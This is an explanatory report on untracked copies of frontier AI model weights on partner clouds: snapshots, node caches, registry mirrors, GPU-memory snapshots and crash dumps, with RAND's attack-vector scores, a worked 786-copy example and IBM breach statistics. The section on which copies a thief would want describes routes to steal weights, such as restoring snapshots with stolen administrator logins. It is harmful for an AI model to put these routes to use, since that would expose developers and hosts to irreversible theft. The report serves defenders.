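# Untracked secondary copies of AI model weights in snapshots, backups, caches and replicas

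## Model weights on partner clouds and why an unlisted copy matters

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the organisation that trained it (the developer). Developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, now sell much of the access to them through other companies' data centres. The weights are therefore also stored on machines owned by a cloud provider, a partner or a customer (the host).

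Ordinary operations on those machines create further copies, such as a nightly disk backup, a standby at a second site, or a test system set up by an engineer. The developer's security team watches the primary copy, which feeds each deployment. Every other stored copy is a secondary copy, whether or not someone made it on purpose. A secondary copy is untracked if it is missing from the developer's inventory. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take whichever is least protected.

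### What weights are, and why a theft is final

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) uses "weights" for all the parameters that a model learns from its training data. The file size is the number of parameters multiplied by the storage each one takes, so one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each, 1 TB at one byte and 0.5 TB at four bits. RAND (2024), the American research organisation that published the report, put frontier models in the terabyte range and expected them to grow.

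That bulk helps the defender. Nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and a transfer of that size is harder to hide, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. But a network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1 TB in under 15 minutes, and a thief may not need the whole file. Nevo and colleagues note that models still perform decently with only four bits kept per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might already provide dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of partly separate sub-networks. They advise assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file.

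The thief also avoids most of the cost of producing the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. After the theft, the thief needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the network. RAND put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

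A company can cancel a stolen password or replace a stolen key, but it cannot switch off a stolen model on a stranger's computers, nor can it apply the monitoring and account bans it uses for its own customers. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing, and the thief can immediately make more copies. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.

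### Who holds frontier weights in 2026

The developer always has its own copies of the weights, but the list of other holders grew in 2026. OpenAI's earlier deal with Microsoft had tied most of its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Under an amended agreement that Microsoft announced on 27 April 2026, OpenAI may serve its products from any cloud. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive.

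Amazon followed within a day. According to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026), GPT-5.4 went into preview on Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for renting out AI models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 became generally available about a month later. AWS states in *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* that inference (running the model to answer requests) takes place on Bedrock's own engine.

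Anthropic also sells through several clouds. Microsoft began offering Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in Foundry, its model service, on the day of their release, 9 November 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists AWS, Google Cloud and Azure as outlets for Fable, alongside Anthropic's own platform. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, offered to all users as Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos. If both run from one set of weights, anyone who steals the weights from a host that sells only Fable also has Mythos.

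A platform can list a model in its catalogue but pass requests on to servers that the developer runs, so a catalogue entry does not settle whose machines hold the weights. For Bedrock, however, AWS states in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it deploys the models within AWS, in a dedicated account for each provider, and that the providers cannot access those accounts. This is meant to keep customers' prompts away from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from searching those accounts for stray copies of its own weights. The developer has to rely on what AWS reports or on any audit rights in its contract.

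AWS says in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* that its staff have no way to sign in to the machines underlying the Bedrock engine. Those machines run only signed and verified software, and they use attestation, a cryptographic check that they are in the approved state. Few developers' own research clusters are likely to have controls this strict. But a copy of the weights outside the engine, such as one in a backup or a test account, is protected only by the controls at its own location.

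Customers are the last group of holders. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two ways to run Google's Gemini models in a customer's own data centre. The "connected" version runs on the customer's hardware while Google manages the software. The "air-gapped" version runs on hardware that Google supplies, with no outside connection. DataCentreNews UK reports that Google says it cannot shut down the air-gapped version remotely. Buyers want this, but it presumably means that an instruction to delete a copy has to go through the customer's staff.

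Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* lists three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early customers. Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, acts as an intermediary by offering Gemini from its own data centres, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). In that arrangement, Google trained the model, Cirrascale runs the data centre, and a third company uses the service.

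### Where a copy can sit in a cloud

Most secondary copies have a technical name that helps an administrator work out where to look. The two main forms of cloud storage are disk volumes, which are virtual hard disks that attach to virtual machines, and object storage, which keeps whole files in named containers, often called buckets. Programs fetch the files in object storage over the network. Trained weights typically start out in object storage. *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* (AWS, 2025) describes companies in which the research team keeps the weights in its own buckets and a separate hosting team has to reach them from elsewhere.

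Once the weights are on a machine's disk volume, other operations can duplicate them. A snapshot is a stored image of a disk at one moment, from which anyone with the right permissions can recreate the disk. A machine image is a template for starting new virtual machines, usually backed by one or more snapshots. If the template came from a machine with weights on its disk, each new machine starts with a copy. A container image packages a program with what it needs to run, and an engineer can mistakenly include the weights. AWS's guidance for machine-learning teams puts model files in object storage and container images in a separate registry, which avoids this mistake.

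Each copy also belongs to an account and a region, so a search of one account in one region does not cover copies held elsewhere. An account is an administrative boundary with its own users, permissions and bills. Large organisations run many accounts, and AWS describes separate ones for testing and for production (the systems that serve real users). A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world. AWS explains in *Share a model for another account to use* that a customised model on Bedrock is, by default, available only in the account and region where its owner created it. Standard models can be spread more widely. Under the "global" option in AWS's *Regional availability by models*, Bedrock may send a request to any supported commercial region in the world, and a region that answers requests needs the weights on its machines.

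Encryption determines whether a copy is of any use to the person who finds it. Cloud providers mostly use envelope encryption, which works with two keys:

1. A data key encrypts the file.
2. A second key, which stays inside a key service, encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can then sit next to the file.
3. To read the file, a program asks the key service to decrypt the data key. The service checks the program's permission first.

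*Encryption of custom models*, from AWS, describes envelope encryption for customised models on Bedrock, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a second key, which can belong to the customer, encrypts the data key. A thief with only the encrypted file cannot read the weights, but permission to use the second key would let the thief read every copy whose data key it protects. If a program writes the decrypted weights to another disk, this encryption does not protect the new copy.

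Cloud platforms have two kinds of logs. The management log records changes to cloud resources, such as a new volume or a new permission on a snapshot. The data log, which is often optional, records reads of the contents. Downloading a weights file from a bucket may appear only in the data log, so if nobody switched that log on, the download may leave no record.

### Additional, less secure copies

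The concern about stray copies of weights comes from the 2024 RAND report, in which Nevo and colleagues sorted the ways of stealing weights into 38 attack vectors in nine categories. In one category, "Bypassing Primary Security System Altogether", the attacker avoids the main defences and finds a path that the security team was not thinking about. Its three vectors are faulty configuration, neglected login routes such as password recovery, and "Additional (Less Secure) Copies of Sensitive Data".

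They distinguish two ways in which such a copy comes about. Someone may make it intentionally, as a backup or a local copy for a research team, while the security team either does not know of it or has not invested in securing it. Or it may survive by accident, without anyone knowing it exists. Their examples of accidental copies are checkpoints (states of the model saved during training), other files left over from training, and a researcher's copy that was meant to be temporary. Asking the right teams may uncover an intentional copy, since it has or had an owner, but an accidental copy can only be found by searching because there is nobody to ask.

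The real cases that Nevo and colleagues cite for this vector all involve data other than model weights. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers exploited database backups that Uber kept in a non-production environment. An unencrypted USB stick that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street in 2017 held details of security patrols and camera locations. These incidents are good evidence that organisations lose track of copies, but weaker evidence about weights, which do not fit on an ordinary USB stick and which far fewer people handle.

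The report also has a feasibility score for each vector and each of five classes of attacker, called operational capacity (OC) categories. These are the scores for additional copies:

| Class | Typical attackers | Score (1–5) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | 2 | 20–40% |
| OC2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | 2 | 20–40% |
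| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 3 | 40–60% |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | 5 | Over 80% |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | 5 | Over 80% |

For amateurs, 28 of the 38 vectors get the lowest score, 1, so additional copies, with a score of 2, are among the easier routes. For state agencies, additional copies are the easiest of the three bypass vectors. Faulty configuration scores no higher than 3, even for the most capable states.

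The scores are for a hypothetical average technology company with only commonplace defences, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps must follow. The 80 per cent in the last rows is therefore not the chance that a state steals a given frontier model this way. The scores are also rounded averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. They differed little about digital attacks like this one, though they agreed more about weaker attackers than about states. So the ranking of vectors deserves more trust than the percentages.

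Each score also includes the chance that the target has the weakness at all. This matters a great deal for this vector, because if an organisation has no stray copies, even a highly capable attacker has none to find. It is one of the few vectors on the list that a defender can largely remove through housekeeping.

### Why centralising copies comes early

Nevo and colleagues also define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop. SL2 should stop most professional opportunists, and it consists mainly of standard good practice applied everywhere. It includes centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems, which they call "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control".

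The other measures at SL2 protect each copy of the weights separately, so a team cannot apply them to a copy it does not know about. Weights must be kept on servers, never on laptops, under strong encryption, with the keys in a key management system. Staff must use hardware security keys to reach the weights, and each access must be logged. The detailed text for SL2 says that a developer's network may contain "multiple untracked copies" and applies the requirements to those too. The developer must either prevent such copies technically or search for them regularly.

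The dependence is clearer at SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. One option at that level lets researchers run any code on the weights but caps the data leaving the machine at, for instance, 1 GB per person per month. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months to copy out a 1 TB model. The cap does not protect the weights if a snapshot of the same disk sits in another account where the cap does not apply. Under SL3, employees therefore may not make additional copies on their own. Each authorised copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one.

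In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed centralising copies of the weights among their urgent priorities. They judged most of these priorities feasible within about a year, and noted that frontier developers had not yet implemented them comprehensively. Their advice was written for developers, and the search at SL2 covers the developer's own network, which excludes a host's backup account. SL3 also bars third-party services from any access to the weights, which is hard to reconcile with a model that several cloud companies resell. Under the commercial arrangements of 2026, many copies have moved to places where the developer cannot carry out the original advice alone.

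Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* still lists additional copies as an attack vector, and later standards, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also call for keeping track of copies. For weights in deployment, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encryption, restricted access and storage on secure servers but not tracking copies, although all three measures presuppose that someone knows which files to protect. Whoever is responsible for hosted weights, at the developer or at the host, has to know where all the copies are and who would notice if someone took one.

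## How one hosted model becomes many copies

A developer may send a model's files to a cloud host only once, but the host's machines may hold hundreds of copies by the time customers can use the model. Most of these copies exist to save time. Frontier models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, and an expensive GPU sits idle until a terabyte of weights arrives. Hosts therefore keep copies of the weights close to the GPUs. Routine backups and tests add more copies for reasons other than speed.

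### Upload, regions and registries

A release starts when the developer uploads the weights to the host's object storage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes object storage as the backbone of storage in AI data centres, with local disks, network disks and shared file systems around it for faster access. The uploaded files become the primary copy, which normally stays until someone deletes it. The host can see this copy, but the developer can see it only if it is stored in an account the developer can access, which is not the case on Amazon's Bedrock.

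A host that serves the model from three regions normally puts a copy in each, because fetching a terabyte of weights from another continent whenever a machine starts would be slow and costly. These copies also last until someone deletes them. The developer probably knows about them, since it usually knows where the host sells its model.

The host then has to get the files to the machines that will run the model. Many AI data centres manage these machines with Kubernetes, open-source software that starts programs across a cluster and decides which machine, or node, each one runs on. Kubernetes fetches programs as container images from a registry, a storage service for them. Qi, Zhang and Zhou (2026) report in *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* that companies often handle weights more casually than programs, with improvised download scripts, manual copying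 between storage buckets, and unsecured shared file systems. Qi, Zhang and Zhou all maintain tools meant to replace these practices, so their account is better evidence that the practices exist than of how common they are.

One recommendation is to pack the weights in the same format as a container image and keep them in a registry. Each package gets a cryptographic fingerprint, so a team can trace any deployment back to an exact version of the model. The registry also controls who may download the package and logs each download and deletion. This improves security, but the package is another complete copy, since the original files remain in object storage. Registries can also replicate their contents automatically, for instance from a central site to smaller ones or to a standby cluster. A replica in a second registry (often called a mirror) stays until someone deletes it or a retention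 rule removes it. The registry's administrators can see the replica, but a developer who only uploaded files to a bucket would have to ask them about it.

Kubernetes now has built-in support for this kind of delivery through image volumes, which let a program open the contents of a registry package as if they were a folder on its own disk. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639*, the proposal for the feature, includes language model weights among its use cases. Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* lists the feature as stable and on by default as of version 1.36. Someone still has to choose to deliver weights this way. When they do, the weights pass through registries, mirrors and image caches that administrators may think of as storage for ordinary software.

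### Copies on every serving machine

A new instance of the serving program needs access to the weights before it can answer requests. The simplest arrangement is one shared disk for the whole cluster. NVIDIA's *Model Caching*, written for its model-serving software Dynamo, describes a one-off job that downloads the model to a shared volume, from which every instance reads. NVIDIA's *Helm Model Caching* describes a similar pattern for a different service, in which the first program to run fills the cache and later ones reuse it. In both cases, the cluster gains one copy, however many nodes it has.

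For large clusters NVIDIA recommends faster methods than a shared disk. A common one is the node-local cache, which puts a separate copy on each machine's own disk. AWS's *Model weights caching and image caching* explains how this works on HyperPod, an AWS service for running clusters of AI machines:

1. An administrator turns the cache on, since it is off by default.
2. Software downloads the weights from remote storage to the local disk of every eligible node. A node is eligible if the model is allowed to run there, so a copy can sit on a machine that is not running the model.
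3. The software labels each node whose cache is ready. Anyone who can query the cluster can list these nodes with a single command.
4. Instances of the serving program on that node load the weights from the local disk.
5. When someone deletes the deployment, the software removes the cached files from the nodes that it filled.

Each deployment has its own cache folder, so two deployments of the same model on one node store the weights twice. If a node fails, the software fills a new cache on the replacement. The disk in the failed machine may still hold the weights, in which case the data centre's staff have to wipe it.

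KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, works similarly. An administrator names a model and a group of nodes, and KServe starts a download job on each node. Its status record lists the number of copies and the nodes that hold them, so it is already a small inventory for that cluster.

However, the record may not cover every copy. Since version 0.18, teams can manage their own caches within their section of a cluster (Spolti, 2026, *Announcing KServe v0.18*). Kubernetes lists these team caches as a separate type of resource, so an administrator who checks only the cluster-wide type would miss them. KServe's *LocalModel Installation* marks the step for cleaning up cached models as optional in its removal instructions. An administrator who removes the caching software but skips that step may leave weights on the nodes with nothing left to report them.

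Other caches are not cleared automatically. Hugging Face runs a large public site for sharing models, and many serving programs use its download library. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, written for an earlier version of the library, says that cached files are "never deleted" from the local folder, so the old version of a model stays when a new one is downloaded. The folder is usually in the user's home directory by default, which an infrastructure team may not think to check. Closed frontier models are not on the public site, so this matters mainly for open models and for companies that keep private models with Hugging Face.

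NVIDIA's packaged model servers, called NIM, also keep weights after the program stops. NVIDIA's *Configuration* recommends saving the weights to a folder on the host machine so that the next start can skip the download. An optional command in its instructions avoids permission errors by opening that folder to every user account on the machine, so any compromised account could read the weights.

The type of storage often determines how long a cache lasts. Intel's *Model Caching* contrasts a temporary folder, which Kubernetes discards when it moves the program elsewhere, with a persistent volume, which stays. NVIDIA's *Caching NIM Models* explains that for NIM caches managed by NVIDIA's Kubernetes software, deleting the cache entry also deletes the volume if the software created it. A volume that an engineer created manually presumably remains.

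Weights inside a container image can also stay on a node by default. Kubernetes keeps the images it has downloaded and removes unused ones when the disk fills up. In OKD, a community edition of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, clean-up starts when the disk is 85 per cent full and aims to bring it down to 80 per cent. An unused image can be removed once it is two minutes old, but a large disk may never get full enough to start the clean-up. On a 10 TB disk, clean-up starts at 8.5 TB, and a 1 TB model with a few small programs would never reach that.

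When hundreds of nodes need the same model at once, a single registry becomes a bottleneck. Qi and colleagues describe peer-to-peer distribution, in which software splits the weights into pieces and has different nodes fetch different pieces first, then exchange them. In their example, 500 nodes each download a 1 TB model, which creates 500 complete copies. A node that gets most of its pieces from its neighbours makes few requests to the registry, so the registry's download log may greatly understate how many machines hold the model. The registry can also trigger "preheating", which fills the caches on chosen nodes before any program there requests the weights.

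Some operators prepare a disk that already contains the weights, save it as a snapshot or machine image, and start each new node from it. The snapshot is a deliberate part of the serving system, but it appears in the account's list of disk snapshots, where it may not be labelled as a model. According to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* (EBS is AWS's network disk service), AWS will not delete the snapshot of a machine image's main disk until someone deregisters the image, even if the image is already disabled.

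A large cluster can still have few disk copies, though. NVIDIA also describes software that streams weights from object storage directly into GPU memory, and a way for a new server to pull them from the GPU memory of a running one. A host that relies on these methods may have no node caches.

### Into memory and back onto disk

The serving program loads the weights into GPU memory to answer requests. This copy lasts only while the program runs, and a large model usually has to be split across several GPUs. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the system does not properly clear GPU memory after a task, the next user of the same hardware may be able to read what is left. For a frontier model, the remnants on one GPU would probably be only part of the weights.

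Software that writes memory back to disk creates a more lasting copy. NVIDIA introduced Dynamo Snapshot in 2026 because a model server can take several minutes to start. It saves the memory of a running program rather than the contents of a disk. Once a server has loaded the model and is ready, Dynamo Snapshot copies the GPU's memory into the machine's ordinary memory and writes everything to shared storage. A new server, on the same node or a different one, can resume from that file in seconds.

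The saved file contains the weights. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the file was 129 GiB (one gibibyte, or GiB, is about 1.07 gigabytes). A newer design stores the weights separately, and they take up 74 GiB. A search of a cluster for files in the usual weight formats would not find the 129 GiB version, because it is a record of a program's memory.

NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* says that, by default, the software deletes automatically created snapshot files along with their deployment, though an administrator can choose to retain them. Two deployments never share an automatic file, even if their settings are identical, and a changed version of the server gets a new one. The feature is still experimental and works best for models that fit on a single GPU. Support for models that span several machines is still in development, which probably rules out most frontier models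 for now.

A crash can have a similar effect by accident. When a program fails, the operating system can save the program's memory to a file, called a crash dump, so that engineers can find the cause. If the weights were in that memory, the dump may contain some or all of them. Whether this happens, and how long the file lasts, depends on the machine's settings. Many administrators disable dumps or limit their size, partly because a dump of a very large program could fill the disk. Engineers may move a dump to another system to analyse it, which takes any weights in it outside the serving cluster.

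Serving software also creates derived copies when it converts a model for particular hardware. NVIDIA offers NIM models in several "profiles", which differ in the numerical precision of the weights and the number of GPUs that share the work. NVIDIA's *Caching Models* describes an option to cache all of a model's profiles, which stores several builds of the same model. A server can also compile its own build, called an engine, and NVIDIA lets the administrator choose its name in the cache. A search for the original file name would miss such a build, and so would a search for the original file's fingerprint, because the contents have changed.

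Quantised builds, which store each weight with fewer bits, are also easier to steal because the files are smaller. Some compiled files are harmless, though. For example, NVIDIA's separate cache for compiled code helps a server start faster but should not need to contain the weights.

### Why snapshots outlive the disk

Backups create further copies. Most organisations back up their disks on a schedule, and AWS has two services for this, Data Lifecycle Manager and AWS Backup. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body ETSI requires AI platforms to support backup and recovery of stored data. The same specification requires protection for stored models, so a host that follows it needs to protect the backups too. But a backup schedule typically applies to a disk regardless of what is on it, so if an engineer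 puts weights on a disk with a nightly schedule, the next snapshot will include them.

Most snapshots after the first are incremental, which means that they store only what has changed. AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* gives this example:

| Snapshot | Data on the disk | New data stored | Data reused from earlier snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 GiB | 10 GiB | None |
| B, after 4 GiB changed | 10 GiB | 4 GiB | 6 GiB from A |
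| C, after 2 GiB was added | 12 GiB | 2 GiB | 6 GiB from A and 4 GiB from B |

The three snapshots take up 16 GiB in total, compared with 32 GiB for three full copies. Each snapshot can still recreate the whole disk as it was when it was taken.

The storage savings are especially large for weights because they do not change after release. The first snapshot of a disk with a 1 TB model stores 1 TB. If little else on the disk changes, the next 29 daily snapshots add almost no data. A manager who checks the storage bill for stray copies would see roughly the cost of one copy, although any of the 30 snapshots can be used to restore the full model.

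Deleting the disk does not delete its snapshots. A snapshot's data is stored separately and does not depend on the disk, so it can serve as a backup. AWS continues to charge for the snapshots after the disk is gone, as AWS's *Why didn't my storage costs reduce after I deleted a snapshot* explains. That charge may be the only routine reminder that the snapshots exist. AWS's *Modify Amazon EBS snapshots* describes clearing them out as standard practice because they accumulate over time.

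Deleting individual snapshots may not remove the weights either. AWS erases a block of data only when no remaining snapshot refers to it. If someone deletes snapshot A in the example after B exists, the 6 GiB that B still uses will stay. An administrator could therefore delete 29 of 30 daily snapshots and leave the entire model in the last one. If someone deletes the weights from a disk that stays in use, a schedule that keeps each snapshot for 30 days will leave them recoverable for about 30 days afterward. AWS's Recycle Bin also keeps deleted snapshots that match a retention rule set by an administrator.

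Snapshots do not always share storage. AWS makes a full snapshot when the new disk uses a different encryption key from the original, or when the earlier snapshot belongs to another account. Moving an incremental snapshot to AWS's cheaper archive storage also converts it to a full one.

The location of a node cache determines whether scheduled snapshots include it. HyperPod puts its cache on disks inside the machine, which EBS snapshots do not cover. But a cache in a home directory often sits on the machine's boot disk, which on AWS is usually an EBS volume. According to Hugging Face's *Understand caching*, newer versions of Hugging Face's library add a small marker file so that backup tools can skip the cache. This works for tools that copy one file at a time and check for the marker. A disk snapshot copies blocks without regard to files, so it includes the cache anyway.

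### A worked example with 786 copies

Suppose that a host serves a 1 TB model under the following conditions:

- It operates in three regions and keeps the primary copy in each region on a network disk.
- Each region has 200 nodes, and every node caches the complete weights.
- The host takes a daily snapshot of each primary disk and keeps it for 30 days.
- It copies each of those snapshots to one other region, in case a whole region fails.
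- Each region has one staging system, used to test changes before release, with its own copy of the weights.
- The weights stay the same for the whole 30 days, and each series of snapshots shares its unchanged data.

| Kind of copy | Calculation | Readable copies | Approximate storage | Who can list them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary copies | 3 × 1 | 3 | 3 TB | Host, and usually the developer |
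| Node caches | 3 × 200 | 600 | 600 TB | Whoever runs the cluster |
| Daily snapshots | 3 × 30 | 90 | 3 TB | Administrators of the account with the disk |
| Cross-region copies | 3 × 30 | 90 | 3 TB | The same administrators, if they check the other region |
| Staging copies | 3 × 1 | 3 | 3 TB | The test team and its account's administrators |
| Total | | 786 | 612 TB | |

A readable copy here means a place from which someone with the right permissions can obtain the complete weights. There are 786 readable copies, but the developer's list may include only the three primary ones, which would leave 783 untracked even if the host has a complete record of them. A customer who only sends requests to the model cannot see any of the copies. If the model runs in a customer's own data centre, that customer's administrators may be the only people who can list them.

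The 180 snapshots account for almost a quarter of the readable copies but only about 1 per cent of the storage. The number of readable copies is the more useful figure for judging the risk of theft, because a thief can restore the model from any one snapshot. Confirming that the weights are gone requires checking the physical data, which remains until the last snapshot that uses it is removed.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If the nodes stream the weights directly into GPU memory, the 600 caches disappear and 186 copies remain. If the primary copies are in object storage and no network disk holds the weights, there are no disk snapshots and the total is 606. If both conditions hold, there are only six copies. But if the node caches are on network boot disks and someone applies the same daily schedule to all 600, the total rises by 18,000 snapshots. Operators have little reason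 to back up serving nodes, which they can rebuild at any time, but a schedule that covers every disk in an account would include them. The example leaves out registry packages, saved GPU memory and crash dumps.

Hosts of frontier models publish little about how they store weights, so the example shows what ordinary, documented tools can produce and is not an estimate for any real host. There is also no accepted standard from which to infer a typical layout. Guo and Tomlinson found in July 2026 that established standards and best practices for AI data centre security were still lacking. A developer that wants to know the actual number of copies will have to get it from its host.

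The default lifetimes matter most when a model is retired. Suppose the host shuts down the deployment in the example and deletes the three primary disks. If the caches work as they do on HyperPod, the software also deletes all 600 cached copies. That leaves 183 copies (180 snapshots and three staging copies). If the backup software keeps applying the 30-day limit, it will delete the last snapshot about a month later. The staging copies have no expiry date, so they remain until someone deletes them.

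### Which copies a thief would want

Some of the 786 copies are more useful to a thief than others. The best target lasts long enough for the thief to find it, contains the whole model, is unencrypted or comes with access to the key, and is somewhere the thief can reach. GPU memory fails most of these tests, since it empties when the machine loses power and each GPU usually holds only part of a large model. A half-finished peer-to-peer download is also incomplete, but defenders should not ignore it, because Nevo and colleagues warn that even a fraction of the weights may be dangerous.

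Node caches hold complete copies of the weights, and anyone with full control of a node can read them. They are by far the most numerous copies, but the risk is smaller than their number suggests. The 600 nodes probably have the same software and the same defences, so an attacker who cannot break into one gains little from the other 599. Having more machines does make it more likely that one has missed an update or has the wrong settings. Still, the number of different sets of defences around the weights is probably a better guide to the risk than the number of copies. In the example, a single staging system with weak controls could add more risk than another hundred well-run nodes.

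Snapshots are attractive to thieves because they can be used without access to a serving machine. Someone who steals an administrator's login can create a new disk from a snapshot, attach it to a machine of their choice and read the weights there, out of sight of any monitoring on the serving machines. The thief also has weeks to do this. If the snapshot is encrypted, the stolen login must also have permission to use the key, which could stop the attack, but administrators who restore backups often need both permissions. A snapshot that the owner has shared with an outside account can be even easier to reach.

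The cross-region copies have the same weaknesses, and fewer people may be monitoring them. Staging copies are readable by design, because engineers have to run the model to test it. Saved GPU memory would also suit a thief because it can sit on storage that many nodes share, as would quantised builds because they are smaller and so easier to transfer.

A defender with limited time should therefore probably start with the 183 snapshots and staging copies, even though the node caches outnumber them by more than three to one. A host whose serving nodes have open internet access might sensibly start with the caches instead.

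## How often organisations lose track of their data

Hosts publish little about how they store weights, so the closest evidence on untracked copies comes from ordinary business data. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* found that 35 per cent of data breaches involved data that the organisation was not managing. The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, conducts this annual study, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. The figure suggests that forgotten data is common, but it is hard to turn into an estimate for weights.

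### Shadow data in the 2024 study

IBM uses the term "shadow data" for data in unmanaged sources that the IT department probably cannot see. Its examples are files that employees share through unauthorised applications or upload to unofficial cloud buckets. The published results do not separate these files from copies made by backups and other automatic processes.

For the 2024 edition, Ponemon recruited 604 organisations from 17 industries and 16 countries or regions, all of which had suffered a breach between March 2023 and February 2024. It looked for organisations that resembled those in earlier editions in industry, number of staff, location and size of breach, so the sample was not random. Its researchers held 3,556 interviews, about six per organisation, with people who knew about the breach, from chief executives to IT staff. This was the first edition to ask about shadow data.

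| | Breaches with shadow data | Breaches without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify | 220 days | 169 days |
| Average time to contain | 71 days | 58 days |
| Total | 291 days | 227 days |
| Average cost | $5.27 million | About $4.5 million |

IBM says breaches involving shadow data took 26.2 per cent longer to identify, but 220 days is 30 per cent more than 169. Dividing the difference by the midpoint of the two numbers gives 26.2 per cent. IBM also reports a 16.2 per cent difference in cost, which gives approximately the $4.5 million in the table, whichever method IBM used.

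The averages are also slightly inconsistent. If 35 per cent of breaches lasted 291 days on average and the rest lasted 227, the overall mean would be 249 days, but IBM reports 258. This may be partly because the overall mean leaves out Benelux, a region new to the study. Some organisations may also have been unable to say whether shadow data was involved.

A "breach" here is any event that could put confidential records at risk. Malicious attacks caused only 55 per cent of the breaches in the 2024 edition, and IT failures and human error caused the rest. Saying that a breach "involved" shadow data does not mean that the attacker got in through that data or that it was less secure than other data.

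Organisations also lose track of data outside the cloud. A quarter of the breaches involving shadow data affected only data stored on the organisation's own premises.

### Why the shadow AI figures are a different series

The next edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), has no figure for shadow data but introduced a measure of "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without their employer's approval or oversight. Of the 600 organisations studied, 20 per cent reported a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11 per cent were unsure. In 2026 the share reporting such an incident rose to 43 per cent, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of the latest edition.

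| Edition | Organisations | Period of the breaches | Measure | Share | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 604 | March 2023 – February 2024 | Shadow data | 35% | $5.27 million |
| 2025 | 600 | March 2024 – February 2025 | Shadow AI | 20% | $4.63 million |
| 2026 | 602 | March 2025 – February 2026 | Shadow AI | 43% | $5.39 million |

The 2024 figure covers data that an organisation has lost track of, while the later ones cover tools that it never approved, so these shares should not be read as a fall followed by a sharp rise. An employee who pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot causes a shadow AI incident without copying any weights. A nightly snapshot of a disk that holds an approved model does not involve shadow AI, but it may well be an untracked copy.

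The two overlap when, for example, an employee downloads an open model to a work computer without permission. This creates a copy of the weights the employer does not know about, but the weights were already public. IBM also warned of "shadow models" in 2024, meaning unapproved models rather than stray copies of approved ones.

The headline findings in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) do not cover shadow data. The nearest measure ComplexDiscovery describes is "shadow IT", which in this study means poor visibility into how many applications an organisation has and where they are. Organisations with this problem had breach costs $201,165 above the average. But an organisation could have a full list of its applications and still not know about a backup of one of them.

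### Data in several places

All three editions also cover breaches of data spread across several types of environment, such as a public cloud and the organisation's own data centre. This is relevant to weights because developers now sell the same model through several clouds and sometimes install it on customers' premises.

| Edition | Share of breaches | Average cost | Days to identify and contain | Days for all breaches |
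|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | $5.03 million | 283 | 258 |
| 2025 | 30% | $5.05 million | 276 | 241 |
| 2026 | Below 30% | $5.39 million | 256 | 247 |

The 2026 cost comes from Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The average for all breaches was $4.99 million; the $6 million that the article's headline gives as the average is the figure for attacks that used AI. The article also reports that data stored on premises accounted for 30 per cent of breaches, more than any other location, so the share for data stored across several environments must be lower. The 2026 times come from *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson.

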